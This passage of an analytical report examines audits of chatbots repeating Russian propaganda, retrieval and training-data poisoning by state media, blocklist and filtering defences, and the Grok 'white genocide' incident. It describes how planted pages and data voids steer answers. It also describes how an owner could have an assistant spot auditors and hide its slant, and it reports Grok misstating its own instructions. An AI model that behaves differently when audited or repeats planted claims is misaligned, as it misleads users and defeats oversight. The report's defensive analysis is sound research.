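Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a test for slants limited to one subject, but the auditor must supply a list of suspected triggers. An auditor can list the parties and candidates in a national election in an afternoon, but nobody outside the town is likely to think of including the port.

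An owner that knows about an audit could also have the assistant recognise the auditor's account or published questions and respond without the slant. Auditors can make this harder by using many accounts and keeping their questions private, but private questions also make the results harder for others to check.

If an outsider planted the text, the owner has good reason to search its training data and remove what it finds. Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because attackers must commit to their text before the developer inspects it. If the owner is steering the model, it holds the records that would prove it, and an auditor would need a leak from an employee or a legal right to inspect them.

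## Audits of public chatbots for planted propaganda

The quickest way for an outsider to steer an assistant is to publish pages for it to find in a search. To see whether this works, researchers ask public chatbots about false claims and check the answers. They report that chatbots repeat propaganda at rates from 5% to about 70%, mostly on questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Much of that gap comes from differences in which questions they asked and what they counted.

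### A news network with few readers

The Pravda network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Many of the network's sites pose as news sites for a particular country or city. It had about 150 sites in March 2025, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news websites. By 2026 it had nearly 300, according to Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes*.

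Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while RT's website had an estimated 14.4 million. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. Like the American Sunlight Project, NewsGuard concludes that a network with so many articles and so few readers publishes for machines. But a contractor paid by the article might also publish many articles that few people read.

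In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media, so he seems to have been thinking of training data more than live searches. The Pravda network republishes stories that Dougan has spread, but NewsGuard does not identify him as one of its operators. His remark shows that someone was pitching the idea to officials, but it is weaker evidence of what TigerWeb intended.

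Another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, seems to have prepared its pages for machines more carefully. It poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it, according to Nilsson-Julien in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Miller reports that 98% of the pages he and his colleagues checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but ordinary publishers who want readers to find them may also allow this. The articles' style is stronger evidence of preparation. They were full of statistics and invented chains of attribution and rarely hedged, a style that models tend to wrongly treat as authoritative. The operation also spread its material across a group of sites that reinforced one another, which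 made one source look like many.

### How a planted page reaches an answer

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, although he had not banned it and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten repeated the false claim, and one cited three articles from a Pravda site devoted to Trump.

A new page can affect an assistant's answer only if the assistant searches the web instead of relying on its training, and the search engine has indexed the page and ranks it high enough. Claude uses Brave's search engine and Gemini uses Google's, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. VIGINUM found that the Pravda network optimises its pages to rank higher. Inventing an event, such as Zelensky banning Truth Social, also helps because hardly any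 other pages will contain all those words.

The assistant then opens some of the results. The attempt fails if the assistant's provider has blocked the planted site, but the assistant can't open many competing sites either. FDD cites research by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites stop AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media, by contrast, are usually free to read and open to crawlers.

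Finally, the model writes an answer from the pages it has opened and what it already knows. It can state the claim as fact, attribute it to Russian media or reject it. NewsGuard also asked whether Trump had ordered the closure of an American military facility in Alexandroupolis, Greece. One chatbot answered that there was no definitive evidence of this but listed three Pravda articles among its sources.

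A planted page has to get through every step to affect an answer, so the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. Suppose an assistant searches the web for 80% of the questions on a topic, a planted page appears in 30% of those searches, the assistant opens it half the time, and the model then states the claim as fact in 40% of cases. The slant reaches 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.8% of answers, close to the 5% assumed for an outsider in the referendum example. Publishing hundreds of copies mainly improves the chances that the assistant finds and opens one. Whether the model then states the claim as fact depends more on the content of the other pages.

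### What the audits measured

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked three questions about each: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% (about 151) repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 of the 450 linked to Pravda articles that made a false claim, so at least 95 answers repeated a claim without such a link. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources, and the other chatbots may have found the claims elsewhere.

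*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, reported a very different result six weeks later. The team asked four chatbots 13 questions, including five from NewsGuard's report. They asked each chatbot each question in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 8% of answers, and four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim.

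Some audits count cited sources instead of claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 15 questions about the war to four chatbots in each of five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state media or a site linked to Russian intelligence or covert operations. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for loaded ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The language made little difference. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

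FDD found that 57% of answers about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan cited state-aligned media. That figure includes Al Jazeera, which receives most of its funding from the Qatari government and by itself appeared in 52% of answers. The more relevant result for Russia is that 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine led to citations of Pravda or the Russian state news agency TASS. FDD ended every question with an instruction to cite sources, which few ordinary users would add. A citation is also weak evidence of a slant, because an answer can cite TASS for what the Kremlin said and still be accurate.

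*GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, July 2026) tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. No reputable outlet would make these claims, one of which was that Ukraine uses dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims, 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer-only model that it has since retired. Mistral also distinguished its bare model from its finished product, so ordinary users may see fewer answers that endorse the claims or leave out the sanctions.

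The same month, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots as the public uses them, asking two questions about each of 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, meaning that their answers challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. This looks like progress since NewsGuard's first audit, but NPR left out questions designed to produce misinformation. In January 2026, NewsGuard still found that 11 AI tools repeated false claims on controversial news topics more than 28% of the time.

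The highest and lowest recent figures were published within two months of each other. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids. The models repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of their answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) describes a much larger study that the two had just published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives.

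| Audit | Published | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 45 on 15 false claims | 10 | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | October 2025 | 13, in English | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 15, in five languages | 4 | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
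| FDD | March 2026 | About 180 | 3 | – | 57% cited state-aligned media |
| Miller and colleagues | July 2026 | On 50 claims, in three languages | 5 | 3,000 | 16.6% served the operation's aims |
| NPR | August 2026 | 30, in English | 6 | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
| GDI | October 2026 | On data voids | 2 | 256 on contested or false claims | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | December 2026 | 6,000 | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

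No company does best on every measure. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. A year earlier, ChatGPT had cited the most Russian sources in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, and Gemini had supported the most false claims in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Mistral did worse than Claude in GDI's test. Mistral's models also finished in the bottom third of an Estonian benchmark of 60 models, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, and Claude models came top, though a Claude model did the scoring. An outsider therefore cannot expect one planted page to work equally well on every chatbot.

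### Why one audit finds 70% and another under 10%

GDI looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. It had not, so mainstream media had no capture to report. Greene and Shapiro instead generated their questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Thousands of journalists have written about the war's main events, so an assistant answering such questions can usually find other accounts.

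The two studies also counted answers differently. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and warned the reader. For example, Claude attributed the capture of Volnoye to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Among the answers that repeated a claim, 60% of Claude's and 20% of Mistral's flagged or contradicted it, while 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. Answers that presented a claim as true made up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. The preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) counted three outcomes separately: arguing the Kremlin's case, giving its perspective without correction, and citing its outlets.

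An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an assistant mentions a false claim in 70% of its answers about data voids and presents it as true in 20%. On well-covered topics, the figures are 15% and 3%. One auditor asks 100 questions about data voids, while another asks 10 about data voids and 90 about well-covered topics.

| Questions | Share that mention the claim | Share that present it as true |
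|---|---|---|
| 100 on data voids | 70% | 20% |
| 10 on data voids, 90 on well-covered topics | 20.5% | 4.7% |

The same assistant scores 70% in one audit and under 5% in the other. Changing only the questions, or only the criteria for what counts, lowers the 70% rate to about 20%.

Researchers can't tell how often real users get slanted answers without knowing how often users ask about data voids. Google told NPR that the questions in NPR's test were "rare". That is plausible, but only the companies have the records to check it.

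Small audits are also sensitive to the choice of claims. With 15 claims, a single one can change the overall rate by almost seven percentage points. Repeating a question helps show how much an assistant's answers vary, but it does not broaden the set of topics. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from no evidence of a Russian takeover to a plain yes.

### What a search engine would have shown

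A chatbot's slanted answer matters less if the user would have found the same claim through a search engine. NPR therefore put its questions to search engines too, and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but both cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

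The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the false claims overall, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links below did. Google's summaries usually debunked the claims, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. These summaries may be a better target than chatbots for an outsider, since more people read them.

FDD found cases in which a chatbot did worse than a search engine. Asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in Google's first 100 results for the same question. An assistant can therefore cite a page that few people would find through Google. But FDD reports only a few such comparisons, so NPR's result is better evidence of what usually happens.

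### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would make assistants cite the Pravda network in answers to all kinds of questions. In their audit, none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited the network, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to questions modelled on obscure Pravda stories. The network copies pro-Kremlin content whether or not Western media cover the subject, so it is probably not targeting gaps in coverage. On this view, assistants cite Pravda because they find no better sources, as search engines did before them.

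They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safeguards, for not publishing all of them, and for treating claims that a chatbot had flagged as if it had simply repeated them. NewsGuard's scoring rules do count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Whether this is fair depends on the caveat. In NPR's test, Meta AI wrongly credited the magazine *Le Point* with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

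The argument that grooming is to blame is stronger if the operator creates the data void by inventing an event and publishing the story on many sites before anyone checks it. Finding a gap in reliable information therefore does not rule out manipulation. A low average rate of repeating planted claims could still harm a candidate, because an operator may only need assistants to repeat one accusation in the week before a vote.

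These explanations are compatible, because an operator who tries to groom chatbots is likely to succeed where there is a data void. The evidence for data voids is good. It includes the pattern of Pravda citations and work by Morgan Wack and others, cited by NPR, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. It is much less clear that the planted pages cause the wrong answers, because without the Pravda network, an assistant might have found the same claim on the Russian site that the network copied it from. Showing an effect would require comparing answers with and without the planted pages, which most of these audits do not do.

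Greene and Shapiro's rate of under 10% includes cases where a model agreed with the Kremlin for any reason, including the influence of the Kremlin's official media and what the model learned in training. Few outsiders have Russia's resources. The assumed 5% therefore looks high for a referendum that national media cover every day.

A rumour invented last week might have more effect per question. If 2% of the 200,000 people who ask about the referendum ask about the rumour, and a third of the answers present it as true, the outsider gets about 1,300 slanted answers. If each answer shifts its reader by 2 points and half of that shift lasts, the total effect is about 1,300 person-points, compared with 50,000 for direct generation. The outsider would first have to spread the rumour by other means to get more people to ask about it.

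### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. In it, a man claimed to be Talarico's former student. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published the next day, reports that the real man whose name the video used says he is not the person shown.

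According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which had also spread the false stories about Zelensky's luxuries. In 2024, Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate.

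Almost a day after the video appeared, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview also repeated it, citing sources that did not mention it. The question was difficult because someone had indeed accused him, but a useful answer also had to explain that the video was fake. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

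In this case, directly generated propaganda brought the accusation to an audience and gave people a reason to ask an assistant about it. The assistants, which had no connection to the account that posted the accusation, then appeared to confirm it. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 planned this. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the group may have benefited from the chatbots' mistake without targeting them. If so, nobody deliberately steered the assistants. But an operator who has seen this work could publish supporting pages alongside the next video.

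The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. That would be surprising, since the video had 850,000 views. Nobody has published how many people asked an assistant about it. Under the referendum example's assumptions, the views would amount to 42,500 person-points. If one viewer in a hundred asked an assistant and half the answers repeated the claim, the assistants would add 4,250 person-points, a tenth as much, so one viewer in ten would have to ask for the assistants to match the video.

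Combining the methods could still be worth the effort, because the extra pages cost almost nothing and the people who ask an assistant are trying to find out whether the accusation is true, when they might otherwise have dismissed it. But the opportunity lasts only until fact-checks appear, after which the habit of asking an assistant works against the operator.

### Blocking the planted sites

One defence is to keep assistants away from known propaganda sites. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly, and FDD wants them to rank state-controlled media lower. A block can take effect as soon as a company lists a site, but DFRLab points out that it cannot remove what a model has already learned in training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), however, describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network before training it.

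GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude, using 34 matched pairs of answers. The blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one of the 34 with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

This test is too small to show that blocking has no effect. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about plus or minus 22 percentage points, so the list could have prevented a fair number of bad answers without the test detecting it. Still, one would expect this result if the claims are also available elsewhere. The Pravda network copies its articles, so blocking it leaves the originals in place. The network also keeps adding domains, which a fixed list would miss.

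Some of the remaining pages are on sites that no company would want to block. *SWARM* (2026), a study of search results on Russian propaganda themes, compared a blocklist with human judgements of each page. The list missed 251 pages that supported a propaganda narrative, and 69% of them were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe instead of Russia. Its author may simply believe this. An assistant that left out such articles would give its users a narrower range of opinion without necessarily protecting them from a covert operation.

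Choosing which sites to demote is also political. A company that adopted FDD's definition of state-aligned media would demote Al Jazeera in answers about Gaza, which many users would consider biased. An owner who wanted to steer an assistant could demote sites in the same way and describe it as protection against propaganda.

Companies can also correct individual answers once someone reports them. Bing stopped producing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Such corrections limit how long a planted claim can mislead users, but someone has to notice the claim first, and a claim about a small town may never attract a fact-checker. Claude's answer about Volnoye suggests another defence, in which the assistant tells the user when it finds a claim only in Russian state media. This requires neither a blocklist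 nor a fact-check.

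## State media in training data

Blocklists cannot undo what a model has already learned in training, and governments that control a large press are best placed to influence what it learns. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that state-controlled media already affect commercial models. Their evidence comes from six linked studies, five of which concern China. They do not accuse Beijing of targeting foreign models, and believe the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional".

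### Official text on unofficial websites

China's Publicity Department, which directs Communist Party propaganda, sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called both sets "state-coordinated media".

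They then looked for the same wording in the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training set built from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two shared, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

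About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The same method matched only 0.13% of documents to Chinese Wikipedia.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so counting official websites misses most of this material. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages contained some official passages rather than a whole article. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages by web address in FineWeb, another public training set, and found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages.

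### What commercial models remember

AI companies keep their training data secret and may have removed state media from it. To check, Waight and colleagues gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

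These percentages do not measure how much state media the models learned from. The researchers chose distinctive, often repeated phrases because models are most likely to memorise those. Many were stock expressions, such as a pledge to follow Xi Jinping Thought, that a model could learn from thousands of pages. The test shows that the training data included official language, but not that this language changed any answers.

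### Training a model on the scripts

The researchers needed a model they could train themselves, so they chose Llama 2 13B, a small downloadable model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained copies of it further, each on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, or ordinary web pages without the state-coordinated material. They then trained each version to follow instructions and had GPT-4o compare its answers to 144 prompts about China with the original model's.

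After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both called China an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable overall, but by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese web text in general, which may itself reflect censorship.

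This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text and observed the result, so it is the best evidence of causation. The effect on a commercial model would probably be smaller, because the scripted articles came near the end of training, when new text tends to influence a model most, and Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text to offset them.

The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially those that share characters with Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, followed by Japanese, then Korean.

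### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from the same material, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. For questions about China, the research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other questions.

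Language models then judged answers from four commercial models. The result would be 50% if the language made no difference. Suppose that the judge always recognises a Chinese answer that really is more favourable, and otherwise guesses:

rate = share really more favourable + (1 − share really more favourable) ÷ 2

The share is then twice the rate minus one. This simple model assumes that the English answer is never the more favourable one.

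| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable | Implied share really more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% | 76% |

These figures show how often the answers differed but not by how much, so a slightly more favorable adjective counts the same as a denial that China is an autocracy.

The researchers found the same pattern with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, using 822 prompts from WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They also estimated that 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. Of these users, 30% wanted information or an opinion, and about half wanted ChatGPT to write something for them, such as a school essay, so some of the slanted text may reach people who never used the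 assistant.

### From China to 37 countries

The sixth study tests whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, because a government has most influence over text in a language that few people write abroad. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more answers in the national language favoured the government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly more critical.

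Questions about the United States in the same languages did not produce this pattern, so it is not simply due to a more polite way of writing about governments in those languages. But the result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ in other ways too. For example, Turkmen and Tajik have little text online, and AI companies may test their models less carefully in those languages.

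Models may also have learned to be cautious about repressive governments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models to write political criticism. On average, they refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about five freer ones. In their reasoning, some models mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. This caution could make answers about a government milder, but it does not easily explain why the answers are even milder in that country's language.

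The studies support one another because each fills a gap left by another. The matched documents show that the text was available, and the memorised phrases suggest that commercial models learned from it. The Llama experiment shows that such text can change answers, and the language comparisons find the expected difference in commercial models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that no single study proves its claim. A direct test would require a company to train two versions of a commercial model, one without the state media.

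### Newer models

Companies had retired most of the tested models by the time the paper came out, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a companion website. According to its *Model Audit* page, every model still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* again links lower press freedom to more favourable answers in the national language.

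The old and new percentages are not directly comparable because the update used different judges and left out questions a model refused to answer. Leaving out refusals removed nearly a quarter of Gemini's questions. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases. But the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, which may explain part of the increase.

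A model can be biased even if its answers differ little between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. The *Cross-Model Audit* also compared models within each language and found that DeepSeek was the most favourable to China in both. Other companies could close the gap between languages without removing the influence, for instance by having their assistants translate every question into a single language before answering.

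A test of finished chatbots found a smaller difference. For NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Stock propaganda phrases appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. Three chatbots, including ChatGPT, repeated more false claims in English. Some wrong answers cited state media that the chatbot had found in a search, so training can explain only part of the difference.

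### Independent news disappears from the archives

When independent news sites block AI crawlers, their articles stay out of new training data. Li and colleagues measured the effect in 118 million FineWeb articles from state-owned, state-funded or state-influenced outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers.

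That increase mostly reflects a decline in the share of pages from public broadcasters. All these outlets together supplied 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, which is still a tiny share.

State media matter more in languages with little other text. State media of all kinds supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. These shares do not measure support for the local government. The researchers also class Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled, because they count the American agency that runs them as state-controlled. The Māori share was 6.8%, all from independent public media.

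Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording and works in a language that few others write in. This applies to more than propaganda, and they found signs of the same effect in a small study of official vaccine schedules.

### Pravda and Glassbridge in Common Crawl

Unlike China's newspapers, which were written for Chinese readers, the Pravda network's articles may be written for machines. In April 2026, DFRLab published an audit of the network's presence in Common Crawl, a web archive that releases about 2 billion pages a month. The archive held 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site provides a directory that makes its pages easier for crawlers to collect, but ordinary news sites do this too.

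DFRLab expects these 40,000 pages to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the page count alone is not enough evidence for that. Even if all the pages were in a single monthly release, they would make up 0.002% of it, and developers filter the archive before they use it.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages because the training data for its test model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Instead, DFRLab gave the model the openings of older propaganda texts to see whether it would reproduce the rest.

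| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A Doppelganger news site | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Empty pages | No |
| Press release from China's state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Almost word for word |

Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names. Their websites load articles only after a browser runs code. Common Crawl's crawler does not run this code, so the articles were left out of its archive. The crawler could read the press releases on the same sites because they load without it.

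A page's presence in Common Crawl proves only that developers could have used it. They may have discarded it as duplicate or low-quality text, and even a page they kept may have had no noticeable effect. If a model reproduces a long passage, it almost certainly learned from that page or a copy of it. But a model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence may still debunk the article's claim when a user asks about it. Failure to reproduce a text proves little, because models can recite only a small part of their training data, so the Doppelganger pages may still have been in Llama's training data.

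### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove propaganda before they train a model. Tilde, a Latvian company, did so for *TildeOpen LLM*, a model for 34 European languages. It first excluded websites on several blocklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde automatically sorted it into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

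Filtering by topic catches propaganda copied to ordinary websites, which a blocklist would miss. But it selects by subject rather than slant, so it would also delete a Russian dissident's essay against the war. Tilde applied it only to Russian, so the same claims remain in the other 33 languages unless they appear on a blocked site. The company tested the model's grammar, comprehension, knowledge and translation, but these tests can't measure whether the filter changed the model's answers about the war.

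Filtering has greater drawbacks in small languages. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, excluding every controlled outlet would remove about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, possibly including some that criticise Beijing. Filtering the training data also doesn't guarantee better answers. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources from its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites in searches, but its chatbot still repeated 38% of the pro-China false claims across the two languages, in one case citing the state news agency Xinhua.

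### Could an operator use this deliberately?

Covert steering requires someone to slant an assistant on purpose, and the evidence on China does not show that. The government scripted news for its own public, and AI companies later collected the text. The Pravda network's operators, by contrast, may well want to influence models, but nobody has shown that its pages have changed a model's answers through training. Waight and colleagues expect governments to try to influence models in future, if they are not trying already. Signs of intent would include an order to keep state archives open to AI crawlers, or large numbers of state articles in languages that few people read.

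This method is slow as a campaign tool because the operator has to wait for a developer to release a new model. A government could not use it to influence a referendum a month away. The government also could not withdraw a message that had become embarrassing, because the model would keep what it had learned.

The operator also has little choice of audience. The effect is strongest in the language of the planted text, so a government mostly influences people who read its own language. China is a partial exception, since its scripted news could also affect answers in the traditional characters that Taiwanese readers use. To influence Americans, a government would have to compete with the whole English-language web. A state that already runs hundreds of newspapers can use this method at almost no extra cost, but the consultant working for the port has no chance of making it work.

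The method is better suited to creating a mild, lasting bias in a government's favour. Suppose that 200,000 users ask about their government, half get a more favourable answer because of state media, each of those shifts half a point towards the government, and half of that shift lasts. The total is 25,000 person-points. This is half the total for direct generation in the referendum example, but the next 200,000 people to ask would add another 25,000 at no further cost. The half-point is a guess, because nobody has measured how these answers affect readers.

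Investigators would also find this influence hard to trace, because an answer based on training data doesn't cite a source page. Even a company that searched its own training data would find that most of the official text came from unofficial websites, with no evidence of whether anyone had put it there for a model to learn.

The bias can carry over to later models, because developers may train them on the same archives. A company can correct particular answers with further training or have the assistant consult better sources, so DFRLab overstates the problem when it calls the damage permanent unless the company retrains the model from scratch. But the company would first have to notice the bias, which is less likely in Turkmen than in English.

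## Cases in which owners and governments slanted an assistant

State media can slant a model that nobody meant to slant. In other cases, a company or government decides how an assistant should answer. It can do this through censorship, an open house style or covert steering, which people often confuse. Suppose an assistant's owner has invested in a new port. If the assistant refuses to discuss the port, that is censorship, and users can see that they got no answer. The owner could instead advertise the assistant as pro-business, which is an open house style that users can allow for. If the assistant discusses the port but leaves out a study of the flood risk, that is covert steering, and users have no sign that the answer is slanted.

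### Grok and "white genocide"

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a version of Grok that replies publicly to posts on X, his social network. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For a few hours that day, Grok replied to unrelated posts by discussing a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of white farmers. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

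Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it. SpaceDaily reported that Grok wrote in a reply to one user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic. According to eWeek, Grok later denied this. A model's account of its own instructions is therefore weak evidence of what they were. X then seems to have deleted many of the replies.

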